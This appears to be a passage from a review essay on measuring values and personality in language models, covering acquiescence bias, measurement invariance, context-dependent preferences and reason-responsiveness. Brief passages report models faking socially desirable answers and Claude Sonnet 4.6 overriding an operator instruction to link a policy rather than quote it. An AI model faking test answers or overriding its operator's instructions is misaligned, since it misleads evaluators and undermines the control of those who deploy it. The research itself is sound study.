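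Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

Bias therefore accounts for 10% of the variation between respondents when the correlation is −0.8, and 90% when it is +0.8.

The same two averages also give estimates of a single respondent's trait and bias. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between F and R, and the bias estimate is half their sum minus the midpoint. For the model that leans high, the trait estimate is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 and the bias estimate is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1, both of which are correct.

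### Results for 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with nearly balanced keying, for which they had the answers of 20,993 people. They gave it to 56 models trained to follow instructions and asked each item in a fresh conversation. Of the models, 46 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. These are the correlations between the forward and reverse averages:

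| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, but excluding them only reduces the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Language models often mishandle "not", which is common in reverse-keyed items, but excluding the reversed items that contain a negation barely changes the results.

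More capable models have less bias, but size alone makes little difference. Among open-weight models, the correlation between the magnitude of bias and the logarithm of parameter count was only −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, and never statistically significant. The proprietary models did better, with typical bias that matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human figure on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but the 81–90% figure comes from a panel made up mostly of small open-weight models, and it would be a mistake to apply it to each proprietary model.

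### Why a biased test looks reliable

Bias also inflates reliability. After rescoring, a forward-keyed item gives the trait plus the bias, θ + b, plus noise, and a reverse-keyed item gives θ − b plus noise. The covariance is therefore Var(θ) + Var(b) between two items with the same keying and Var(θ) − Var(b) between two with opposite keying. If the variances are 0.1 for the trait, 0.5 for the bias and 0.4 for the noise, items with the same keying correlate at 0.6 and items with opposite keying at −0.4. A ten-item test with no reversed items would then have an α of 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. Reversing five of the items would lower it to 0.32 with the same respondents and traits.

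Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real tests. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task for a single trait. Five came from the Big Five questionnaire and 24 from a set of tests of risk preference that 1,507 people had taken. Across the 29, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On tests with few or no reversed items, α in models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced tests, the items were nearly unrelated, and one α fell to −0.52.

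The risk tests included questionnaires and tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. A model that prefers risk should pick the risky lottery whether it is labeled A or B, whereas a model that prefers the letter B will pick B either way. A task in which the risky lottery always had the same label could not distinguish a preference for risk from a preference for that label. Replacing questionnaires with tasks therefore does not solve the problem unless the researcher also balances the labels.

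The researchers repeated the analysis in ten conditions, varying whether the model could see its earlier answers, whether they used its written answer or the probabilities it assigned to each answer, and the direction of the response scale. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't separate bias from trait because all the items still point the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for only half the items, which might separate the two without new questions, but nobody had tested this when they wrote.

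### How a choice of items can manufacture a profile

In the example, the model that leans high has a neuroticism of exactly 3, the midpoint. A test with only items like "I worry about things" would give it a 4 and make it look anxious. If all the items were like "I keep my cool", the model would still answer 4, but the analyst would rescore this as 2 and the model would look calm. This can happen in practice because many widely used questionnaires have few or no reversed items.

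Meyer and colleagues calculated both profiles for every model, using the instruments with enough items of each kind. Their index of average bias measures how far apart the two profiles are. Proprietary models averaged 0.23, open-weight models averaged 0.48, and the average human scored 0.09. The comparison with humans is a little unfair, because the human score comes from averaging many people's answers, which lets one person's tendency to agree cancel out another's tendency to disagree.

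The paper's abstract slightly overstates the case when it describes psychological profiles as "artifacts of the instrument used to measure them, not properties of the models". The researchers report that each model's bias is stable in direction and size, at least among tests of a similar type. Such a stable habit of answering is a property of the model, even though it isn't neuroticism or a taste for risk.

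The cause of the bias is unclear. Some of the models lean towards disagreement, although training to please users might be expected to make them agree too much. A bias towards socially desirable answers would not produce this pattern either, because it would raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism whichever way the items were worded, and so would count as trait in the equation.

### Could all the models share the same traits?

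These calculations use variances between models, so if every model had the same strong trait, Var(θ) would be zero and bias would account for all the remaining differences. Suppose three models all have an agreeableness of 4 and biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward averages are 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and their reverse averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The correlation is +1 and the bias share is 100%, yet all three models are clearly agreeable.

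A shared profile is quite plausible, since developers generally want their assistants to be friendly and conscientious. It would also explain why Zierahn and colleagues found so little variance between models. They compared the same models before and after instruction tuning, and found that the tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) also warns that models can drift towards answers people approve of.

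Meyer and colleagues' own panel provides evidence against a shared profile. Their estimates for individual models cluster near 3, the midpoint, on every trait. If the models were all strongly agreeable and were responding to the content of the items, they would have agreed with the forward items and disagreed with the reversed ones, and their agreeableness estimates would have been well above 3.

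This is a good reply for the panel as a whole, but an estimate near the midpoint can mean either that a model has a moderate level of the trait or that it ignored the questions. Any respondent that gives the same answer to every item gets an estimate of exactly 3, whatever its disposition. The limits of the scale can also pull estimates towards the midpoint. A respondent with a trait of 4.5 and a bias of +2 would need to answer 6.5 on forward items, but the scale stops at 5, so the estimate of the trait falls to 3.75. Estimates near the midpoint are therefore much more informative for models with little bias, and it would help to know where the most capable models fall when analysed separately.

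Even a clearly desirable profile would be open to interpretation. Researchers studying socially desirable responding gave models the same questionnaire under two instructions, to answer honestly and to make a good impression, and measured how far the scores moved. A large difference shows that the model can fake its answers, but a small one might mean either that its "honest" answers were already flattering or that it really is agreeable.

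### The wrong test or nothing to measure

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the tests are unsuitable for models or the models lack stable dispositions. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model. A model might have dispositions that only a test written for models would detect.

Two studies suggest that better tests find more structure in models' answers. In one, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave them to 25 models 30 times each and found five factors that replicated well, with an α of at least 0.93 for each. The high α proves little by itself, for the reasons given above. The number of factors is better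 evidence, because a general tendency to agree would push all the items in the same direction and produce only one factor. As the title suggests, the self-reports may not match the models' behaviour.

The other study comes from the same research group as the work on bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as how positive, how funny or how masculine each word is. They divided the variance of the ratings into four parts: what all the models agree on, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular response to each word, and noise. A general bias cannot produce the third part. If one model rates "thunder" as more exciting than other models do, but doesn't rate words in general that way, the difference must have something to do with thunder.

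These particular responses made up 16.9% of the variance on average. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from those of other models. So models differ in ways that response bias can't explain, but this falls far short of showing that they have values. On the scale that is probably closest to an evaluation, how positive or negative a word is, the share was only 4.8% because the models largely agreed. Bias was substantial on the morality scale, where models rated how strongly a word is connected with morality, not whether anything is right or wrong. Kriegmair and Wulff also used a single set of instructions for each scale, so some of the peculiarities might disappear under different instructions.

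### From personality to values

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, and they say the results may not extend to other domains. The average bias differed between these two domains, at 0.51 on the risk tests and 0.30 on the personality tests. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included more about personality tests. The bias on a value questionnaire could be higher or lower than either.

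*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined whether models can recall the items of well-known questionnaires, identify how they are scored, and aim for a particular score. Most of the models were familiar with the questionnaires, which included two on values, the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. A model that recognises a question and can identify how it is scored might answer the forward and reversed items consistently without revealing anything about what it values outside the test.

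Huang's comparison of "approve" and "oppose" is the closest thing to a reverse-keyed test of moral judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst on it, despite being far more capable than most models in the panel of 56. Response bias is therefore a problem for moral questions too, though Huang's figures do not measure the share of variance between models.

Other evidence gives more support for attributing values to the models. *GYROval* presents a model with two legitimate courses of action and counts how often it picks the one associated with a given cultural value. The researchers varied the role and the topic for all 20 models, and the language and the randomness of the output for 11 of them. Scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. This suggests that the level of a score depends heavily on the test, while the ranking depends more on the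 models. However, a constant preference for the first option would also keep a model's rank stable, so a stable order is good evidence only when each value appears equally often in each position.

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated in *Utility Engineering* are harder to explain as products of the instrument, because pooling the answers from both orders balances out any bias toward an option's position. Their finding is compatible with that of Meyer and colleagues, who ask why one model's score differs from another's, while *Utility Engineering* tests whether a single model's choices are consistent. Models that had all absorbed the same ordinary preferences from human writing would differ little from each other, but each would still rank outcomes consistently.

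The view that apparent values are products of the instrument is strongest when applied to scores from unbalanced questionnaires. Its defenders need a different argument for results from a balanced set of forced choices, such as that forcing a choice creates a preference the model would not otherwise express.

### Human surveys fail invariance tests too

Someone who thinks models have values can reply that research on people often lacks measurement invariance too. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely test for it and that violations are frequent.

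The best-known dispute on this point concerns Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines twelve survey questions on autonomy, gender equality, personal choice and having a say in decisions. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested the index across ten cultural zones and found that it fails even configural invariance, the weakest kind. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was very low, insignificant or negative. Only the questions on choice, about divorce, abortion and homosexuality, were comparable across countries, and only by an approximate standard.

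Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already told earlier critics that such tests are the wrong way to judge a measure of values, a defence that Sokolov rejects. They consider such a measure valid if a country's score is related to other things as theory predicts, even if the items barely correlate among individuals. They also regard the index as formative, meaning that the items define the score, much as a price index is defined by the goods in it. A price index can be useful even if bread and rent don't rise together. Factor analysis instead assumes that a single underlying value causes the answers to all the items.

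In *Non-Invariance*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) added an arithmetic argument. If nearly everyone in a country gives the highest possible answer to two questions, the answers vary little, so the correlation between them will be weak. In a country where the average is in the middle of the scale, the same two questions can correlate strongly. The invariance test then fails even if people in both countries understood the questions in the same way.

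Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues disagreed on all three points in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). They objected that Welzel and his colleagues had not given enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative, that statistical methods for answers in ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale, and that correlations with outside variables presuppose comparable scores. Fischer, Karl and colleagues made the related point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (2023) that a score can have all the expected correlations and still be biased. Welzel's team held to their position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

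The dispute continues, though several recent contributors favour a looser standard. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) argue in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that groups can be compared without measurement invariance. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison.

In one case, the argument from arithmetic weakens the case against attributing values to models. GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some personality items did not vary, so Peereboom and colleagues could not analyse them. But if a respondent denied enjoying cruelty 400 times out of 400, its answers would also have no variance, and that would not show that it had no attitude to cruelty. A failed factor analysis is therefore weak evidence against a value when all the answers are at one end of the scale.

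The crowding of answers at the end of a scale doesn't explain the positive correlations between forward and reversed items, because crowding tends to weaken a correlation rather than turn a strong negative one into a strong positive one. The human sample also passed this test, with correlations of −0.69 or below, so critics who apply it to models are using a standard that people can meet. Treating the score as formative would not solve the problem either, because the average of a model's answers would still depend on how many of the items were reversed.

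The degree of invariance required may depend on how the score will be used. Kusano and colleagues (2025) argue in *The mismeasure of culture* that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparing cultures, and point out that the idea grew out of concerns about fairness in high-stakes assessment of individuals. An audit that decides whether a company may release a model is closer to that original use than to a comparison of countries. An auditor who has to pass or fail one model cannot accept the distortion in individual scores that a researcher could accept when studying whether models in general lean towards emancipative values.

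## The view that values belong to a model in a context

Some researchers think that a language model has a different set of values for each kind of context, and that it is a mistake to ask for a single set. A person can be described in the same way. If a manager argues with her colleagues but defers to the chief executive year after year, she isn't contradicting herself, and people who know her can predict how she will behave in a meeting better from who else is coming than from her average assertiveness.

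If values belong to a model in a context, a change in score between settings may be part of what the researcher should be measuring. The same change would be evidence against attributing the value to the model if apparent values were products of the instrument.

### Stable patterns in people

In 1995 the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that much of the variation in a person's behaviour follows stable patterns. They described personality through if-then patterns, which *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) defines as stable patterns in how individuals respond to different features of a situation. According to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), the theory holds that a situation selectively activates some of a person's goals,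 values and expectations. The manager wants both to win arguments and to keep her job, and the chief executive's presence activates the second goal.

Averages can hide such patterns completely, as these invented assertiveness scores show:

| | With colleagues | With the boss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A test that reported only the averages would show no difference between Ana and Ben. But one table can't show that either person's pattern is stable. Ana, for example, would have to score about 6 and 2 again next month.

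A related account, Whole Trait Theory, treats a trait as a distribution. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) describes the theory as connecting relatively stable distributions of a trait with momentary states. An extravert has quiet moments, but the centre and spread of the distribution stay roughly the same.

### A stable order instead of equal scores

Requiring equal scores in every context would rule out if-then patterns from the start. Psychologists often require only rank-order stability, which is the correlation between the order of individuals on two occasions. If everyone is two points less assertive in front of the boss, the order doesn't change, so rank-order stability is perfect. In the straight-line equation for measurement, this is an intercept that shifts equally for everyone. Ipsative stability applies the same idea within one individual, whose values are stable if they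 keep their order across contexts, for example with honesty above tradition in both.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA applied these ideas to language models in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a standard values questionnaire after conversations about chess, poetry, grammar, history and jokes. The topic significantly shifted the scores on all ten values, as did the format of the question. Writing the question as C++ code instead of a chat message lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction. The researchers concluded that a model is like a "superposition of perspectives" rather than an individual, and that using one always induces some perspective.

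The follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), measured stability directly in 21 models, again after conversations on unrelated topics. Without an assigned character, the most stable model, Mixtral, kept its ten values in much the same order, with an ipsative stability of 0.84, while one version of Llama 2 scored only 0.17. Studies of young people found stabilities of 0.66 over two years and 0.59 over eight. The comparison favours the models, since years of growing up should change values more than a conversation about chess.

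Rank-order stability is measured across a population, so the researchers had each model play 50 or 60 characters. No model's rank-order stability exceeded 0.50, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 in the human studies. Mixtral's fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while its ipsative stability held steady, because the characters were drifting towards a similar set of values.

These models are now old, and the numbers are mostly of historical interest. Also, low rank-order stability means only that no single ordering of the respondents holds across contexts, and each respondent may still have a pattern of their own. Ana and Ben swap places between colleagues and boss, so their rank-order stability is −1, the lowest possible value, yet both may be perfectly predictable.

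### The same choice in five contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence for this view in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, for which they collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They had reason to expect context to matter, because models learn from sources with very different values, such as newspapers and Reddit. They argue that later training changes a model's style more than it changes what the model absorbed from those sources.

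They varied the deployment context with a line at the top of the prompt telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Another line, after the two options, told it to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, neutral version had only the question. They tested Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, had more objective answers. Each model saw each pair 20 times in each order and context. For each question, the researchers then tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They discarded choices that reversed when the options swapped places.

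To compare the effect of context with that of more trivial changes, the researchers reran the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with a paraphrased prompt, and again with different values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| Change, Llama-3.3-70B | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
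| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The threshold for significance was 0.05, so chance alone would produce about 5% of positive results. Temperature is therefore indistinguishable from no effect. So, more or less, is paraphrase, since 30 independent tests of nothing would yield three or more positives about 19% of the time. Context clearly does something. Across all five models it also had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, from 15 of 60 in the smallest Llama to 33 of 60 in Claude. (Part of that gap may reflect statistical power. Claude's choices usually survived a swap of the options, and a consistent respondent makes small shifts easier to detect.)

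The paraphrase test used only one alternative wording, so it doesn't prove that wording never matters. A stricter test on the rankings, which corrected for the number of comparisons, gave a similar contrast, with 8.9% of results significant for paraphrase and 35.6% for context.

An earlier audit had reported that ChatGPT favours the Global North, meaning roughly the richer countries. Trhlik and colleagues also found that, relative to its own average, each of the five models moved towards the Global North in the neutral version and towards the Global South in the vlog. The gap between the average ranks of the two groups of countries changed by 1.9 places across contexts on the questions of taste, but by only 0.4 on the objective questions.

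The second experiment repeated the forced choices from *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted in seven regions, animals saved, and threats to the AI itself. Rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

The two figures are compatible. The rank correlation is

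ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places that an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With n = 50, a correlation of 0.96 allows the squared moves to average nearly 17, so a typical outcome can move about four places. Extremes such as nuclear war keep the correlation high, while the order of saving a life in South Asia and saving one in Europe is much less secure. Rankings within the category of human life correlated at only 0.71, averaged over the models, between the two contexts that disagreed most.

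The 60.8% figure needs careful interpretation because each outcome could differ between any of ten pairs of contexts. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant. Overall, the results suggest that the broad priorities were stable, while the finer ones often depended on the task.

### Why a bare question is also a context

Someone who thinks a model has a single set of values might treat the neutral version as the real measurement and the other four as distortions, because a question with no task attached seems to elicit the model's own values.

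Trhlik and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the neutral version is free of influence. If it were, it would plausibly fall somewhere in the middle of the other versions. But it sat near the northern end of each model's range in the country experiment, and in the utility experiment it was the second most divergent version, after Reddit. The models' written reasoning for the neutral version was formal, close in vocabulary to their reasoning for news articles, and had more hedging words than in any other context.

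Someone asked without context which of two countries is better also has to guess the occasion, such as a quiz, a survey or small talk. A model's training text contains many quizzes and surveys but few questions without context. Removing the task from a prompt removes one set of cues and leaves the model to rely on others.

This is the most persuasive part of the case against a single set of values. Earlier audits mostly asked bare questions, although people mostly use models for tasks. Even if there is some reason to treat the answers to the neutral version as the model's own views, an auditor who wants to know how a model will treat countries in a news article should test it while it is writing one.

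### How much noise could do to the exchange rates

The study's most striking number is that exchange rates between outcomes shifted 2.47-fold at the median. It is also the weakest.

In each of the five contexts, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The result can't fall below 1, so noise can only raise it. If each utility had an independent random error of 10% and context had no effect, the ratios would have an error of about 14%. The largest of five random draws is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the smallest, so noise alone would produce a result of roughly exp(2.3 × 0.14), or 1.38. Errors of 28% in the utilities would be enough to produce 2.5.

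An error of 28% is implausible for nuclear war, which has a utility far from zero and appeared in 980 choices per context, but it is quite plausible for receiving one dollar. If receiving one dollar has a utility of 0.10 in one context and 0.05 in another, every rate with it as the denominator doubles, even though the model's attitude to a dollar has hardly changed.

Setting the utility of "no change" to zero causes a further problem. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 3, and a context makes "no change" less attractive by 1. The utilities become 2 and 4, so their ratio falls from 3 to 2, even though the model's preference between the two outcomes has not changed. This may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured "no change" when writing for Reddit.

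The researchers also say that context can nearly double the monetary equivalent of a life, because the ratio of the utility of saving a life to that of a large sum of money varied 1.89-fold. But this follows only if utility is proportional to money, so that two million dollars is worth twice as much to the model as one million. Under the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted in *Utility Engineering*, the dollar amount could change by much more.

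Resampling the choices from a single context five times and calculating the same statistic would show how much of the 2.47 is noise. Trhlik and colleagues have released the data, so this should be easy. The figure also seems to depend a good deal on the procedure. In one of their checks, Qwen answered without reasoning first, and its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36, about what errors of 10% would produce. The rank shifts are better supported, because they tested these against resampled data.

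### A changed value or a changed guess about the user

A speechwriter who works for two candidates will praise low taxes for one and public spending for the other. Her speeches differ because she has worked out what each client wants, and nobody concludes that she has a separate set of values for each client.

A model writing a vlog could be doing the same. The vlog context moved the country rankings furthest south, and the researchers point out that it requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver the script. This is close to assigning the model a character. When writing for Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money higher than it did elsewhere and was relatively favourable to a housing market crash. It seems more likely that the model was producing the sort of thing people post there than that it had come to value debt.

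Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its inference about what the user expects, but they say their conclusion holds whatever the cause. That is true of the claim that results from one context are a poor guide to another, but not of the stronger claim that the model's values differ between contexts, because the speechwriter's output varies just as much while her values stay the same.

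The factual questions serve as a control, because a country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a vlog. Context still significantly changed the choices in 16 of the 50 comparisons on life expectancy, so it can shift answers without any value being involved. Values or tastes may account for the larger shifts on the other questions, but a sizable part of those shifts would have occurred anyway.

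The effect on countries persisted without the reasoning step. When Llama-3.3-70B answered immediately, 41 of 60 comparisons were significant, up from 22 when it reasoned first. The model therefore didn't need to draft a post to choose as a poster would. It could still have been choosing on a poster's behalf, since the prompt specified what it was writing in both cases.

A model's stated preferences can also depend on who asks. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model and the tests it has undergone, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Trhlik and colleagues' summary of the finding, preferences between pairs of options shifted substantially with who asked and how, though the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The questioner's identity doesn't affect which option is better, but it might indicate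 what the answer is for. A person would also describe a job differently to an employer and to a friend.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model a task and then asking for a choice that the user will never see in the finished text. It could also tell the model that the user has no preference and wants the model's own judgment. If the differences between contexts disappeared, they probably came from guesses about the user, but if they remained, they would greatly strengthen the case for values that vary with context.

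### A distribution with a stable centre

A milder version of the view holds that a model's answers vary with context, but around a central tendency. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, tested 106 models on 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question with 625 different backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on ten values and described each model by a distribution, with a mean and a spread, much as Whole Trait Theory describes a person.

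Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 21 representative models each varied less across all their answers than people do within any one country. But the models' means were far from the human means, and this difference accounted for about 92% of the statistical distance between models and national populations. The researchers conclude that models have values, in the sense of a structure of preferences that stays stable across contexts.

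Their account of the variation is a sum:

expressed value = baseline + effect of context + effect of reasoning + remainder.

Some of the variation in scores seems to follow regular patterns. Social norms had significant effects on eight of the ten values, and hierarchy on six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism moved easily, while those for universalism and benevolence barely moved. Once the researchers included the effect of reasoning, the equation explained about 60% of the variance on average.

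The baseline is harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues measure it with an empty system prompt and a direct answer, and interpret it as the disposition stored in the model's parameters. If Trhlik and colleagues are right about bare questions, the baseline is the value the model expresses in another context. Averaging over the 625 backgrounds avoids that problem, but the average depends on which backgrounds the researchers chose, and a set with fewer threats and more vlogs might give a different result.

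A centre can also be stable because of response bias rather than values. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias keeps its direction and size across similar tests, and a model that strongly tends to pick one end of the scale would produce a tight cluster in every background. A better test would calculate each model's centre from half the backgrounds and check whether it predicts the model's choices in the other half, preferably in a different format.

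### Telling a pattern from instability

If every change of answer counted as a new member of the family of values, an erratic model would just have a large family, and no result could count against the view. Proponents therefore need a way to distinguish Ana, who reliably behaves differently with her boss, from someone whose behaviour varies erratically.

Repetition is the obvious place to start. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) describes a method from research on people that measures the same individual many times in similar contexts. A pattern should recur when the context does, even if the wording is new. The paraphrase experiment on Llama-3.3-70B provides such a test. The figures below give its lean towards the Global North on the questions of taste, measured in places in the ranking:

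| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The lean varied by two places between contexts, while the paraphrase moved it by at most a third of a place within any context. The vlog had the weakest lean at every temperature. An if-then pattern should look like this, although most of the pattern here is the difference between the vlog and the other contexts.

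It is less clear that the pattern belongs to this model in particular. Nearly everyone is quieter in a library than at a party, and that says more about libraries than about anyone's personality. The breakdown that Kriegmair and Wulff used for word ratings also works here, with contexts in place of words:

score = model + context + model's own response to that context + error.

The second term is the same for every model. Since all five models leaned further south in the vlog, much of that shift belongs in this term. Ana's pattern, which differs from Ben's, belongs in the third term. Researchers can separate the third term from error only if they repeat each combination of model and context.

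Trhlik and colleagues did a calculation of this kind in a smaller experiment, in which nine models wrote essays, posts and scripts on 100 topics and software rated the texts for emotion and personality. On average, the model accounted for 40% of the variance, the context for another 40%, and the combination of the two for 20%. However, the scores typically differed from those of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points, so we can learn little about values from the breakdown. A similar analysis of the 1.2 million choices would be more informative.

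A real pattern should also extend to new cases. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, people respond to features of a situation, so someone who knows which features matter can predict behaviour in an untested situation. A Reddit post differs from a school essay in its formality, its audience and the opinions readers expect, and the five contexts differ in all of these at once. Researchers could vary these features one at a time, then predict the model's choices on another social media site. If the prediction failed, "the model's values on Reddit" would be little more than a label for a set of results.

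Even a pattern that recurs, differs between models and extends to new contexts may be hard to defend. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in no region when the context was a news article, a Reddit post or a bare question. Writing a school essay is not a reason to care less about a death, even if this if-then pattern turns out to be stable.

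## The view that values should change with reasons and with nothing else

The objection to Claude Sonnet 4.6's school-essay ranking assumes a fourth view of values, on which a respondent's answers should change when, and only when, the reasons change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) turns this view into a two-part test for moral decisions. A model's verdicts should stay the same while the morally relevant features of the situation stay the same, and respond when those features change.

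The main attraction of this view is that it explains how a value can stay constant while the answers change. Suppose that a model chooses between two options, A and B, by adding up considerations:

lean towards A = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + …

Here s₁(x) is how strongly the first consideration favours A in situation x, and is negative if it favours B, while w₁ is the weight the model gives to considerations of that kind. On this account, the weights are the model's values. Rewording the question changes none of the strengths, so the lean should stay the same. A new reason changes one of the strengths, so the lean should shift even though the weights have not changed.

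Changing the reasons also lets a researcher measure a weight. If the lean rises by 0.75 when the strength of the first consideration rises from 0 to 1, then w₁ is 0.75. Only rewording the question can show whether the answers are stable, but not how much weight each consideration has.

### Stability and responsiveness

Write p(x) for the probability that the model picks A in situation x. Let N be the set of meaning-preserving changes, and R the set of changes that add or strengthen a reason for A and alter nothing else that matters. The test then has two conditions:

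- Stability: p(n(x)) = p(x) for every change n in N.
- Responsiveness: p(r(x)) ≥ p(x) for every change r in R, and p(r(x)) > p(x) for at least some of them.

Responsiveness allows ties because a minor reason may not sway a firm respondent, and a respondent that already picks A every time can't pick it more often.

Four imaginary respondents show why both conditions are necessary. The figures are the probabilities that each approves of a doctor helping a patient to die:

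| Respondent | Original case | Reworded | Patient has repeatedly asked to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows reasons | 40% | 40% | 69% |
| Always says no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Changes with everything | 40% | 75% | 69% |

The respondent that always says no and the one that flips a coin both pass the stability condition perfectly, but neither responds to anything in the case, so their stability is no evidence of a value. The last respondent's answers shift in the right direction when the patient asks to die, but rewording alone shifts them further, so the request may not have caused the shift. A study that made only one kind of change would mistake one of these three for the first respondent.

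An absolute opponent of assisted dying would also give 0% in all three columns, and it would be odd to say that such a person has no values. The test can avoid this mistake by including a change that matters to the absolutist. If the doctor were instead offering pain relief that wouldn't shorten the patient's life, someone who opposes killing could approve, while a respondent that always says no would still say no.

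Real models fail in both ways. In one of the three scenarios that Libert and colleagues gave to nine models, a customer signing up for a financial service asks an AI agent about its data policies. The agent has instructions to link to the policy rather than quote it, but the customer clearly wants a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the direct answer nearly every time, whatever the wording. The researchers then settled the matter by adding facts that made everyone involved want the same thing. In some versions, the legal team reported errors in the agent's documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online, yet Claude often still gave the direct answer. It picked the agreed option in about 72% of the settled cases, even though half of them called for the direct answer it already favored. GPT-5.4 failed in the other way, getting every settled case right but choosing erratically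 in the unsettled ones.

Libert and colleagues combine stability, responsiveness and two other properties into a single score, and warn against training models on it. The easiest way to score well may be to hold a rigid rule with a list of exceptions.

### Equal choices for equivalent descriptions

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an experiment in which students chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three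 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although it was the same programme in both versions.

Each student read only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version, since 72 minus 22 is 50.

Tversky and Kahneman compare such reversals to changes in the apparent heights of mountains as a traveller moves. If one peak looks taller from the valley and another looks taller from the ridge, at least one impression is wrong, even if the traveller can't tell which. They argue that a rational preference between two options likewise should not reverse when only the description changes. They later called this principle description invariance and considered it "so basic that it is tacitly assumed", according to Shlomi Sher and Craig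 McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*.

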